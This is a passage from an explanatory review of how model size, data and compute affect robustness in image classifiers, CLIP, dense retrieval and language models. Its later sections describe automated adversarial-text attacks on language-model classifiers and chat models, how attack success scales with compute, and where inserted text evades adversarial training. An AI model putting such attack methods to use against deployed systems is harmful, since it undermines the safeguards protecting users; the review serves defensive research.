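These results don't show that computation matters more than design. The last network took about $1.4\times10^{21}$ FLOPs by the formula above, roughly seven times the computation used for the 2023 record, and there is no natural way to compare a sevenfold increase in computation with one set of design rules. The first two networks also trained on 50 million synthetic images from one generator, and the last two on 300 million from three, so the gains credited to a better split and to more computation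 include whatever the additional images contributed.

The original network was also already strong in this comparison, with a large model and a great deal of data, and Peng and colleagues' rules had helped least under those conditions. Nobody in this comparison applied the redesign and the better split together. Bartoldson and colleagues chose to keep the standard WideResNet because it was the most widely used architecture for the problem. Their networks already had the smooth activation function that makes such a difference on ImageNet, so the baseline included one architectural improvement.

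Finally, these differences are small and come from single training runs. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* reports that its copy of a published network reached only 59.92% accuracy, compared with the published 63.58%, despite careful checks of the code and settings. That discrepancy is larger than any gain in the table. The third row is still fairly convincing, because the law predicted in advance that a smaller network would do better. The redesign's gain of 0.38 points is too small to interpret.

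### The predicted ceiling

If the network and the data grow without limit, the first two terms of the law vanish and only the floor remains. Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss into accuracy with a straight line fitted to their runs:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

With perfect synthetic images, the floor of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. The same calculation gives about 84% for images from the paper's best generator, so better images would raise accuracy by around six points in the long run.

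More computation closes the gap to the ceiling very slowly. At the best split, the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to $C^{-0.117}$, so halving it takes about 370 times as much computation. The next table applies the fitted constants to perfect images.

| Training computation (FLOPs) | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 81% |
| $10^{25}$ | 86% |
| $10^{30}$ | 89% |
| unlimited | 90% |

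Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That estimate is for recognising only ten kinds of object in thumbnail images. They conclude that real progress needs more efficient training algorithms and better architectures.

The estimate of $10^{30}$ shouldn't be taken literally, since it extends the law almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. The ceiling is uncertain too. A second version of the law, which describes the effect of poor images differently, has a floor of 0.52, corresponding to a ceiling of 87%. The accuracies also come from an attack about one point weaker than AutoAttack. Above all, the measured floor is for one family of networks and essentially one training recipe, so a different design could have a lower one.

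### Attacked images that fool people too

No network can recover all of the missing 10%, because the attack sometimes changes what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues give the example of a photograph labelled "horse" in which people no longer see a horse after AutoAttack has altered it. A network that gives the same answer as those people is scored as wrong, because the label is still "horse".

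To find out how common this is, they took the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their record-setting network and asked three people and GPT-4 to classify them. They counted an image as valid if two of the four named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer showed their label. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. In the rest, the people couldn't make out any clear object.

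The people classified about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly on average. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that they would also have got the other 7,371 test images right, since the network had. Under that assumption, average human accuracy is 90.46%, very close to the ceiling that the scaling law predicts.

The ceiling is therefore partly due to the benchmark, which includes images that people can't label correctly either. Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, but the gap between them remains about 17 points.

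The human study is small. Its four judges were a neural network and three members of the research team who already knew CIFAR-10. The human raters never saw the 7,371 images they were assumed to get right, so 90.46% is an upper estimate. It also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack searched for changes that would fool the network rather than people. Some of the raters' mistakes were not due to the attack. They did about 25% better on the unaltered versions of the same images but still got a good number wrong, presumably because photographs that are hard for a strong network are often blurry or odd to begin with.

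Both figures rest on many approximations, so the close match between 90% and 90.46% is probably partly luck. The match is better evidence that there is some ceiling below 100% than that the ceiling is at 90%.

Invalid images may also do harm during training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker attack used in training could turn the same horse into something between a horse and a dog, which adversarial training then teaches the network to call a horse. The developer thus unintentionally adds a form of label noise, which is a concern under the law of robustness. The researchers suggest that filtering out such images might lower the floor, but they don't test this.

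### Why another study found even smaller gains

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, published a year earlier, reached a gloomier result. It reports on 320 adversarially trained WideResNets that differed in size, activation function, loss, number of attack steps and length of training. Some had a million synthetic images to train on and others had none. The best accuracy at each level of computation followed

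$$\text{accuracy}\propto \text{FLOPs}^{0.01}$$

Ten times the computation therefore multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to the computation, with an exponent of 0.95. Bartoldson and colleagues' law predicts a gain of about 2.5 percentage points from a tenfold increase starting at $10^{21}$ FLOPs, with images from their best generator.

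Differences in data probably explain most of the disagreement. With at most a million synthetic images, extra computation could only go into larger networks, more attack steps or more passes over the same images. Under the later law, this uses computation inefficiently, because it shrinks the first term but not the second. The 2023 results also support this explanation. Accuracy rose faster with computation when the networks had synthetic images, and model size mattered more. Without synthetic images, the choice of loss and the averaging of parameters during training made a large difference.

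The two studies also describe the trend with different formulas. A power law for accuracy would eventually predict more than 100%, so it is useful only within the range of the experiments. The experiments covered two orders of magnitude of computation on one data set, without repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14%, more than ten points below the record at the time. So the exponent of 0.01 describes what happens when computation grows faster than data, and it shouldn't be used to forecast what a good balance of the two could achieve.

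### Beyond ten classes and small images

Both laws come from CIFAR-10, and their numbers don't carry over even to CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images at the same size but divides them into 100 classes instead of ten. In RobustBench's table of April 2026, the best network for CIFAR-100 classifies 42.66% of images correctly under the same attack. This network is a WideResNet-70-16 from 2023, trained with 50 million synthetic images. The same method, with the same architecture and number of synthetic images, reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10. The claimed ceiling of 90% therefore applies only to CIFAR-10, which is an easy task, and a scaling law for CIFAR-100 would need its own constants.

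ImageNet is closer to practical image recognition, with larger photographs and 1,000 classes. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared adversarially trained transformers and ConvNeXts on it and found that minor changes to the architecture and training scheme significantly affected robustness. The most notable change was replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with convolutions. This helped even more against kinds of attack that the networks hadn't trained on. The result agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding about overlapping filters, and it means that a scaling law fitted to one architecture could be several points off for a nearly identical one.

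Bartoldson and colleagues left ImageNet and transformers for future work. Later studies cover larger tasks but don't test the law directly. In one, *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with networks of the same or a similar architecture trained without adversarial training. On average, the robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because no figure exists for the exact one, but all the ImageNet comparisons use the same architecture.

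The most robust networks lose less ordinary accuracy than this average suggests. The ten most robust on CIFAR-10 classify 93.65% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 87.49% for all 98 robust networks in that group. On ImageNet, the figures are 77.94% and 73.12%. These networks differ in many ways, so Bunzel's figures can't show that computation is the cause, but they do show that developers haven't had to give up ordinary accuracy to move up the ranking. The top ten on ImageNet are still 13 points less accurate than the best ordinary networks of any design, which is a large loss in exchange for protection against changes of 4 brightness levels.

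In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger scale, testing 36 ready-made vision models trained on up to 22 billion images. The test images had visible changes, such as coloured geometric masks over the image, corruptions and artistic styles. The attack success rate was 3.2 points lower with ten times as many training images, and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many parameters. The 3.2-point figure doesn't correct for model size, and models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the effect of data alone could be even smaller.

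These trends look steeper and more encouraging than the ones for CIFAR-10, but they concern an easier problem. The attacker in this study had no access to the model and didn't search for the most damaging change to each image, and few if any of the 36 models got their results from adversarial training. The results are therefore better evidence of how models handle unfamiliar images than of how they withstand a determined attacker.

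One smaller experiment in the study does bear on adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues trained three copies of ResNet-50 further on ImageNet pictures, half of which were covered with geometric masks. The networks learned to handle masks with new shapes but not new colours. More computation for this kind of training would have given them more practice with the chosen masks, but they would probably have remained weak on colours left out of the training.

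## Unfamiliar images: model size, amount of data and kind of data

Adversarial training prepares a network for changes to images that its developers can describe in advance. But unaltered images can also look unlike the training data, such as a sketch instead of a photograph, or a chair lying on its side. Networks that are larger or trained on more images tend to do better on these unfamiliar images, but mostly because they do better on all images. Improvement beyond this general gain comes mainly from training on new kinds of images rather than on more images of the same kind.

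### Separating robustness from accuracy

Suppose one network correctly classifies 80% of standard test images and 75% of unfamiliar ones, while another correctly classifies 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on unfamiliar images, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points between the two sets, compared with 5 for the first. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce effective robustness, which compares a network's accuracy on unfamiliar images with the accuracy expected from its performance on standard ones.

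They plot many ordinary networks on a chart, with accuracy on the standard test along the horizontal axis and accuracy under distribution shift along the vertical one. With both axes stretched near 0% and 100%, the points fall close to a straight line. The line gives $\beta(x)$, the expected accuracy under shift for a network with ordinary accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a network $f$ is its height above the line:

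$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy under shift. One common test of this kind is ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet's own test set. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, say that most ImageNet networks lose 12 points on it. If the loss were 12 points at every level of accuracy, the two networks would compare like this:

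| Network | Standard test | Under shift | Expected under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 75% | 68% | +7 |
| Second | 90% | 76% | 78% | −2 |

The second network is still the better choice for unfamiliar images, because it gets more of them right. Effective robustness is more useful for finding causes, because it shows whether a change in training did more than improve the network in general.

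A network can also gain effective robustness while becoming less accurate under shift. Taori and colleagues tested whether small differences between video frames change a network's answer. Adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the line, but their accuracy under this shift was 8.5 points lower than that of comparable networks without adversarial training. A useful change should therefore raise both effective robustness and accuracy under shift.

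### What 204 networks had in common

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. The networks included 78 ordinary ones, 86 that used a method meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. Seven of the conditions were natural shifts, which use unmodified images. One of these, ObjectNet, shows everyday objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles.

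Most of the methods meant to improve robustness did not help with the natural shifts. Changing the architecture mostly moved a network along the line, although the ordinary networks ranged only from AlexNet to EfficientNet and so left out vision transformers, which do better on unfamiliar images. Robustness to artificial changes didn't carry over to natural shifts either. The correlation between effective robustness on corrupted images and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, and for adversarial attacks it was −0.05. A high RobustBench ranking is therefore not evidence that a network will do well on new photographs.

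Only training on a larger and more diverse data set helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small and inconsistent. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line. Networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points. Another network, trained on 300 million images instead of the 1.2 million in the standard training set, was 0.2 points below the line.

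To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its kind, Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the images per class, and on subsets with fewer classes. Accuracy fell as the subsets shrank, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 didn't change. More images of the same kind therefore raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 only as much as expected from the gain in accuracy on ImageNet. The experiment used no more images than ImageNet contains, so it can't rule out a different effect with hundreds of millions of images.

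### What made CLIP robust

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with text from the web. CLIP learned to match each image with its own text better than with the texts of other images. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. CLIP models lost only 6 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the usual 12, and did unusually well on sketches and other renditions of objects.

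OpenAI's researchers had already found that architecture and model size didn't affect CLIP's effective robustness. Fang and colleagues tested the five remaining possible causes one at a time.

**Training-set size.** They relied here on the earlier experiments with random subsets, which changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

**Learning from language.** Researchers recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that photographers had posted on Flickr for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on these images and texts using CLIP's method, and another with the same image architecture on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two networks had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's trained text network improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

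More than a hundred experiments varied the wording of the phrases that CLIP compares with an image. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect, because random guessing is equally inaccurate on every test and so loses no accuracy under distribution shift.

The **contrastive loss** is the training objective that pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. Networks trained with several such objectives on ImageNet images alone gained little or no effective robustness.

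**The training distribution.** The remaining possible explanation for CLIP's robustness was the kind of images it had trained on. Fang and colleagues tested this with about 15 million Flickr images. They trained a network on the images without any text, then labelled about 11% of the images by searching the captions for class names and used these labels to train an ordinary classifier. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, while a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The classifier had no language model but nearly the same effective robustness as CLIP, so CLIP's robustness seems to come from its training images.

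This is good evidence that language and the contrastive loss are not the main causes. The evidence against dataset size is weaker, because none of these experiments varied the amount of data at a scale near 400 million images. Captions still matter indirectly, because they let developers use varied images from the web without paying anyone to label them.

### Which images help

Data sets can be diverse in many ways, and later studies tried to find out which of these affect robustness. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources of images and text, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best for every shift. Shutterstock was best for sketches, and Reddit was best for objects in unusual positions.

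Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 15 million images, half from Flickr and half from LAION, a large collection from the web. The models' effective robustness was between that of models trained on either source alone. This was still true when the researchers used all 30 million images. A developer who doubles a data set by adding a weaker source can therefore lose effective robustness, though overall accuracy may still rise.

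If some images help more than others, it makes sense to filter the training data. LAION used an existing CLIP model to discard web images that didn't match their text, and new models trained on the rest were more robust to some shifts. *Scaling (Down) CLIP* (2024) ranked 3.4 billion image-text pairs by how well they matched, then trained models on the best 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. It also concludes that data quality matters, but mostly from tests of general performance.

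Another explanation of CLIP's success is that the web contains many drawings and paintings, so a test on drawings may not be unfamiliar to CLIP. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used them to build a classifier that separates photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings. By a strict count, renditions made up at least 7.9% of a 200-million-image version of LAION (about 16 million images), compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

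They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier labelled as photographs with high confidence. This model did much worse on renditions. An earlier study had removed images that closely resembled the test images and found that CLIP still did well, but the filtered data contained many other drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web data only creates an illusion of generalisation.

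Training on some styles does help models with others, so the claim above goes too far. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on data sets of similar size with different mixtures of styles, and tested them on sketches of a fixed group of classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
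| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes that were possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding clip art, paintings and other styles to the training data gave the model about two fifths of the improvement possible with the right sketches, and the rest required actual sketches. Even adding sketches could hurt slightly, perhaps because the model learned that every sketch must show one of the classes it had seen as sketches. No mixture of training images helped with very rough, quickly drawn pictures.

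The same experiments also cast some doubt on the claim that language adds nothing. Ordinary classifiers became more robust with more styles too, but CLIP remained more robust than they were.

### How model size can look like data

None of these experiments compares the benefit of more data with that of a larger network. Zimmerli and colleagues tried to make this comparison with their 36 ready-made models, which had 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and had trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered the test images in six ways, none of which used a model's gradient. They applied the corruptions, the artistic styles and two sets of geometric masks, randomly changed colour, contrast and brightness, and cut out objects and placed them on black or noisy backgrounds.

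The drops of 3.2 and 13.4 points given earlier come from fitting the average attack success rate to the amount of data and to the number of parameters separately. The researchers also fitted it to both together:

$$\text{attack success rate}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}D-12.53\log_{10}N$$

where $D$ is the number of training images and $N$ the number of parameters.

| Fall in attack success rate, in points | Ten times the images | Ten times the parameters |
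|---|---|---|
| Fitted separately | 3.16 | 13.39 |
| Fitted together | 0.46 | 12.53 |

The benefit of data almost disappears in the second row because of confounding, which occurs when a second factor varies along with the one under study and also affects the result. Here that factor is model size, which had a correlation of 0.59 with the amount of data.

The effect is easy to calculate. Among these 36 models, ten times as many training images went with about 1.6 times as many parameters on average. According to the joint fit, 1.6 times the parameters lowers the attack success rate by about 2.7 points:

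$$12.53\times\log_{10}1.64\approx 2.7$$

Of the 3.16 points for data in the separate fit, only 0.46 come from the data itself. The other 2.70, about 85%, come from differences in model size. The figure for parameters changes much less, because data's own effect of 0.46 points is too small to distort it much.

### What the joint fit leaves out

The estimate that ten times the data lowers attack success by only half a point understates the benefit of more data, because it combines data sets of different quality. The largest sets in the study came from the web and were selected less carefully. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted web and non-web data sets separately, ten times the images lowered attack success by about 4.4 points in each group. At the same number of images, models trained on web data were about 7 points more vulnerable. These separate fits don't correct for model size, however,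 and no fit in the study accounts for size, amount and quality together.

Comparisons between more similar models in the study also suggest that 0.46 is too low. Two CLIP models had the same size and almost the same network, but one trained on 400 million images and the other on 2.5 billion, selected in a similar way. The attack success rate was 27.1% for the first and 24.3% for the second, equivalent to a drop of 3.5 points for ten times the data. For another network, BEiTv2, the rate fell from 25.4% to 20.1% when training included 14 million labelled images instead of 1.2 million. The larger set also covered many more classes, so this gain reflects both the amount and the kind of data.

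Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than scale. Their best evidence is DINOv2-G, which was trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images. It had the lowest attack success rate of all the models, 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not match it.

DINOv2-G is also one of the largest models in the study, with 1.1 billion parameters. The joint fit predicts about 20% for a model with its size and amount of data, so size accounts for much of its good result but leaves about 10 points unexplained. Careful selection of images, the training method or the network's design could explain the rest.

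A second outlier suggests that data selection isn't the only way for a model to be more robust than the fit predicts. SwinV2-L, a transformer with 198 million parameters trained on 14 million ordinary labelled images, had an attack success rate of 16.8%, compared with a predicted rate of about 30%. Its advantage probably comes from its architecture or training recipe, but the study's fits can't separate the two because they include no term for either.

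The evidence that the training objective affects robustness is the weakest. On average, attacks succeeded against 34.3% of images for models trained with labels, 28.4% for those trained on images alone and 27.9% for those trained on images with text. The models within each group varied so widely that the researchers call the effect of the training method limited, although their summary lists it among the decisive factors.

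So the study shows that something besides model size and amount of data matters a lot, but not that it matters more than they do. In the joint fit, the difference between the smallest and largest models accounts for about 27 points, more than any other effect the researchers estimated. Filtering for quality can also make a model less robust in some ways. A CLIP model trained on 2 billion strictly filtered images was more robust to colour changes than the one trained on 2.5 billion, but the strongest circular mask fooled it 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the other model. The researchers suspect that the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

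### When accuracy explains the effect of size

Unlike effective robustness, attack success rate doesn't compare a model with others of equal accuracy. Some of the benefit of size could therefore come from larger models being more accurate on familiar images, which usually makes them more accurate on unfamiliar ones too. Kirupakaran (2026) tested this for one kind of change, shrinking the image, in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*.

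The study covered 20 ready-made ImageNet networks from seven families, with 3.5 to 88.6 million parameters. For each one, Kirupakaran found the smallest image scale at which the network kept a set share of its full-size accuracy. Ordinary accuracy $A$ explained 79% of the variation in this scale $S_c$, with the fit

$$S_c=1.639-1.282A$$

A network with 70% accuracy therefore needed an image at about 74% of full scale, and one with 80% accuracy needed only about 61%. Parameter count by itself explained 37% of the variation, but adding it to a fit that already included accuracy explained only another 0.1%. Adding the architectural family raised the share explained from 79% to 86%. That increase could easily be chance, because describing seven families takes six extra terms and there were only 20 networks.

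Larger networks may still help, despite this result. If more parameters make a network more accurate, and that accuracy makes it tolerate smaller images, then a fit that holds accuracy fixed removes this benefit of size. In the previous example, correcting for model size was right because having more training images doesn't by itself make a network larger. Here, correcting for accuracy tests only whether size does anything beyond improving accuracy, and for these fairly small networks it apparently didn't.

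The preprint also misinterprets its results for individual networks. Swin-T had a higher $S_c$ than its accuracy predicted. The preprint describes this as better tolerance of small images, but it defines $S_c$ so that a higher value means a network needs a larger image, so Swin-T did worse than predicted. This error doesn't affect the main result.

### Model size and data in text search

Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) studied text search in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*. Dense retrieval turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers best match the query's. The researchers trained their own models instead of comparing ready-made ones, varying the size from 0.5 to 87 million parameters and the data from 30,000 to 480,000 pairs of queries and matching passages. They then tested the English models on 18 collections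 that the models hadn't trained on, and the Chinese ones on five.

Loss on the unfamiliar collections fell smoothly with both model size and data. In a law that combines the two, and with unlimited data, the loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ as

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{M}{N}\right)^{\mu}+\delta$$

where $M$ is a constant and $\delta$ is a floor. The exponent $\mu$ was 0.38 for ordinary searches but only 0.10 for a measure of robustness that averages unfamiliar collections with attacks. Ten times the parameters would therefore remove 58% of the loss above the floor for ordinary searches and 21% for robustness. With an unlimited model, ten times the data would remove 83% of the loss above the floor for robustness. On a fixed budget, a larger model leaves less money for data, and robustness starts to suffer before ordinary performance does.

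This is nearly the reverse of what the 36 image models suggest, where size mattered much more than data. The text-search result compares the two factors more reliably, because the researchers changed them separately and kept the data source the same. But its models are tiny, and the laws may not hold for much larger ones. Liu and colleagues nevertheless extend the laws to a leading 7-billion-parameter model, and estimate that improving both its robustness and its ordinary performance by 10% would require 175 billion parameters and ten times the data.

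Another attack pushes a document up the search results by replacing important words with synonyms. Models with ordinary training generally became more robust to this attack as model size and the amount of data increased, but too erratically to fit a scaling law. After adversarial training, robustness followed both model size and the amount of data closely enough to be predicted.

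## Language models under attack: size alone and size with adversarial training

Language models behave much like the text-search models just described. With ordinary training, larger models are only sometimes better at resisting attacks. Adversarial training quickly improves models of every size, and larger ones need fewer examples and cope better when the attack changes slightly. But at every size tested so far, attackers have gained more from extra computation than defenders have. This might change for much larger models, though there is little evidence for that.

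Most of this evidence comes from Howe and colleagues, who ran the same attacks on models of different sizes, the largest about 1,500 times as large as the smallest.

### The models, tasks and attacks

The researchers turned each language model into a classifier by replacing its last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs one of two answers. This removes some parameters, so their Pythia classifiers have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion. They also tested Qwen2.5, a newer family, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained every classifier on 20,000 examples of its task.

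There were six classification tasks:

- whether an email is spam
- whether a film review is positive
- which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful
- which of two is more harmless
- whether two passwords match
- which of two words is longer

The last two tasks used only Pythia. A seventh task tested whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 refuse harmful requests, and another language model judged the replies.

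Each attack was an automated search for a short piece of misleading text to add to the input. The simplest tried text at random, and two stronger ones repeatedly refined the text they had found. The researchers ran longer searches on some tasks than on others to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%. These rates can therefore be compared between models on the same task, but not between tasks.

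### Size without adversarial training

On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference. Because the effect of size varied by task, testing only film reviews or only spam could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether larger models are more robust.

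Pythia models share their training text, so these comparisons come close to isolating the effect of size and the computation that goes with it. They are evidence against the claim that size alone reliably makes models robust, although size helped a great deal on film reviews.

Results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed. Larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and there was no obvious benefit on helpfulness. The differences between sizes were smaller than for Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect that the training data also contributed, because larger models had generated much of it.

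The refusal task was the exception, as robustness there rose steadily with size. The researchers credit safety training, which the chat models had received and the classifiers hadn't. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test chat models of the same sizes without safety training. The smallest model also refused only 56% of the harmful requests before any attack, compared with 98% for the largest. The attack success rate counts only requests that a model refused at first, so the smallest model's rate is based on far fewer requests.

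### What more computation buys the attacker

Attack success varied erratically with model size but rose smoothly with the attacker's computation. Howe and colleagues describe the trend with the formula

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

where $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ is the computation spent on the attack. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model, the task and the attack. When success is rare, the formula reduces to

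$$\rho\approx 10^{b}\kappa^{a}$$

If $a$ is 0.5, for example, a hundred times as much computation raises the success rate from 0.1% to about 1%.

Every step of the search runs the model being attacked, so attacks on larger models take more computation even with the same number of steps. To remove this effect, the researchers divided the attacker's computation by the computation used for the model's original training. Larger models still usually had a smaller $a$, so attackers gained less from extra computation. On word length, however, size hardly affected how much the strongest search gained from extra computation, and the random search gained more on larger models.

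Larger Pythia models consistently took more attack steps to break. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps, so attacking the larger ones required more compute mainly because each step ran a larger network. This protection also uses more of the model owner's compute, because the owner has to run the larger network for every ordinary answer.

### Adversarial training at different sizes

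Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially, using Pythia at every size and Qwen2.5 up to 7 billion parameters. In each round they attacked the current version of the model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. They made the attacks stronger each round because a model soon learned to resist the early ones.

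On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, with only 1,000 attacked examples. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most of the image networks discussed earlier.

Adversarial training also took little computation compared with the original training. On the spam task, an attack using 0.0001% of a Pythia model's original training computation succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the original computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

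Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but used more computation to get there. The largest Pythia model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the computation needed to train on one example grows roughly in proportion. To match the smallest model's total computation, the largest would have to learn from about 1/1,500 as many examples. The smallest model went through 60 rounds and the largest went through five, so the largest still used over 100 times as much computation in total.

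Needing fewer examples is valuable when each one is expensive, as when people write the attacks. It matters less here because a program generated the attacks.

It also doesn't show that larger models learn faster from attacks, because models of different sizes improved at similar rates. Those that started with an advantage kept it but didn't increase it. The larger models may have needed fewer rounds mostly because they were more robust to begin with.

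### When the attack changes

A developer rarely knows which attack will come, so Howe and colleagues also tested the trained models on attacks absent from their training. Training against the strongest search protected models of every size against a weaker one. Training against random text gave less protection against the strongest search, reducing its success rate from above 95% to below 75% for small models and helping large ones less. The researchers suspect that small models had learned a simple rule, to ignore odd-looking text in general, which was less useful to the larger models.

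During training, the misleading text always came at the end of the input. When the attacker inserted it 90% of the way through instead, large Pythia models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the attacker put the text at the beginning.

The result for text inserted at the beginning is less certain because the researchers ran that attack, which takes a lot of compute, only once per model. The benefit of size also depended on the task. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model's protection carried over to attacks that inserted text near the end on the spam task, but not on the harder harmlessness task.

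Size helped adversarial training generalise somewhat to attacks outside the training examples. It didn't remove the problem seen in image networks, which remained weak against geometric masks in colours they hadn't been trained on. Developers of larger models still have to train them against varied attacks.

### The balance between attack and defence

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on a single input, and how this changes as the defender does more adversarial training. This is the relationship $A=kD^{p}$ from the discussion of Sutton's argument, with $A$ for the attacker's computation and $D$ for the defender's. Taking logarithms turns it into a straight line:

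$$\log A=\log k+p\log D$$

The exponent $p$ is the slope of the line. As before, cheaper computation favours the defender only if $p$ is above 1. The slopes below are illustrative, not measured.

| Slope $p$ | Cost of an attack after the defender spends 4 times as much |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as high |
| 1 | 4 times as high |
| 1.5 | 8 times as high |

At a slope of 0.5, a defender who uses four times as much compute only doubles the compute an attacker needs. If the attacker's available compute has also grown fourfold, the attacker now has twice what the attack requires.

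The measured slope was below 1 for every model size, which favours the attacker. The attacker's advantage was larger when the attack differed from the one used in training.

### Why larger models might favour the defender

The slope describes what happens when the defender keeps the same model. A defender can also switch to a larger one, which moves the whole line. In the experiments, attacks on larger models cost more relative to adversarial training. This example with invented numbers shows how both findings can be true:

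| Defence | Defence computation | Attack computation needed | Attack divided by defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Small model, more adversarial training | 400 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Larger model, more adversarial training | 400 | 80 | 0.20 |

Training the small model four times as much doubles the compute needed for an attack, as expected at a slope of 0.5. Using the same 400 units to train the larger model makes an attack take eight times as much compute as at the start. If the last column kept rising with model size, it would eventually pass 1, and attacking one input would take more compute than the adversarial training.

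Howe and colleagues say the defender could gain the advantage if the trend continues. That is a long extrapolation from their largest adversarially trained model, which has 11.6 billion parameters, and they don't estimate how large a model the defender would need. The trend also comes from classifiers with two possible answers, while a chatbot or agent can fail in many more ways.

Better methods could help either attackers or defenders. A more efficient search would reduce the computation needed to attack models that developers have already released. For defenders, the researchers point to forms of adversarial training that take less computation because they alter a model's internal representations instead of searching for adversarial text.

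The comparison also counts only adversarial training as defence computation, leaving out the much larger amount needed to build a bigger model. That is reasonable for a company that wants the bigger model anyway, but not for one that would choose it only for security. On the other hand, the defender does adversarial training once, while the attacker needs computation for each input. An attacker who has to start again for every email could find even an attack that takes fairly little computation unprofitable. This matters less to an attacker who needs only one success or can reuse the same text.

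### Human attackers and safety training

Automated searches miss attacks that a person might think of. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early study with human attackers, also found that the effect of size depended on training. Its 324 paid participants made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters to say harmful things.

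The researchers tested four versions of the model at each size. The first was a plain language model, and the second was given a prompt with examples of good behaviour. The third generated 16 replies and kept the least harmful ones. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the language model learns to write replies that get higher scores from a second model trained on people's preferences.

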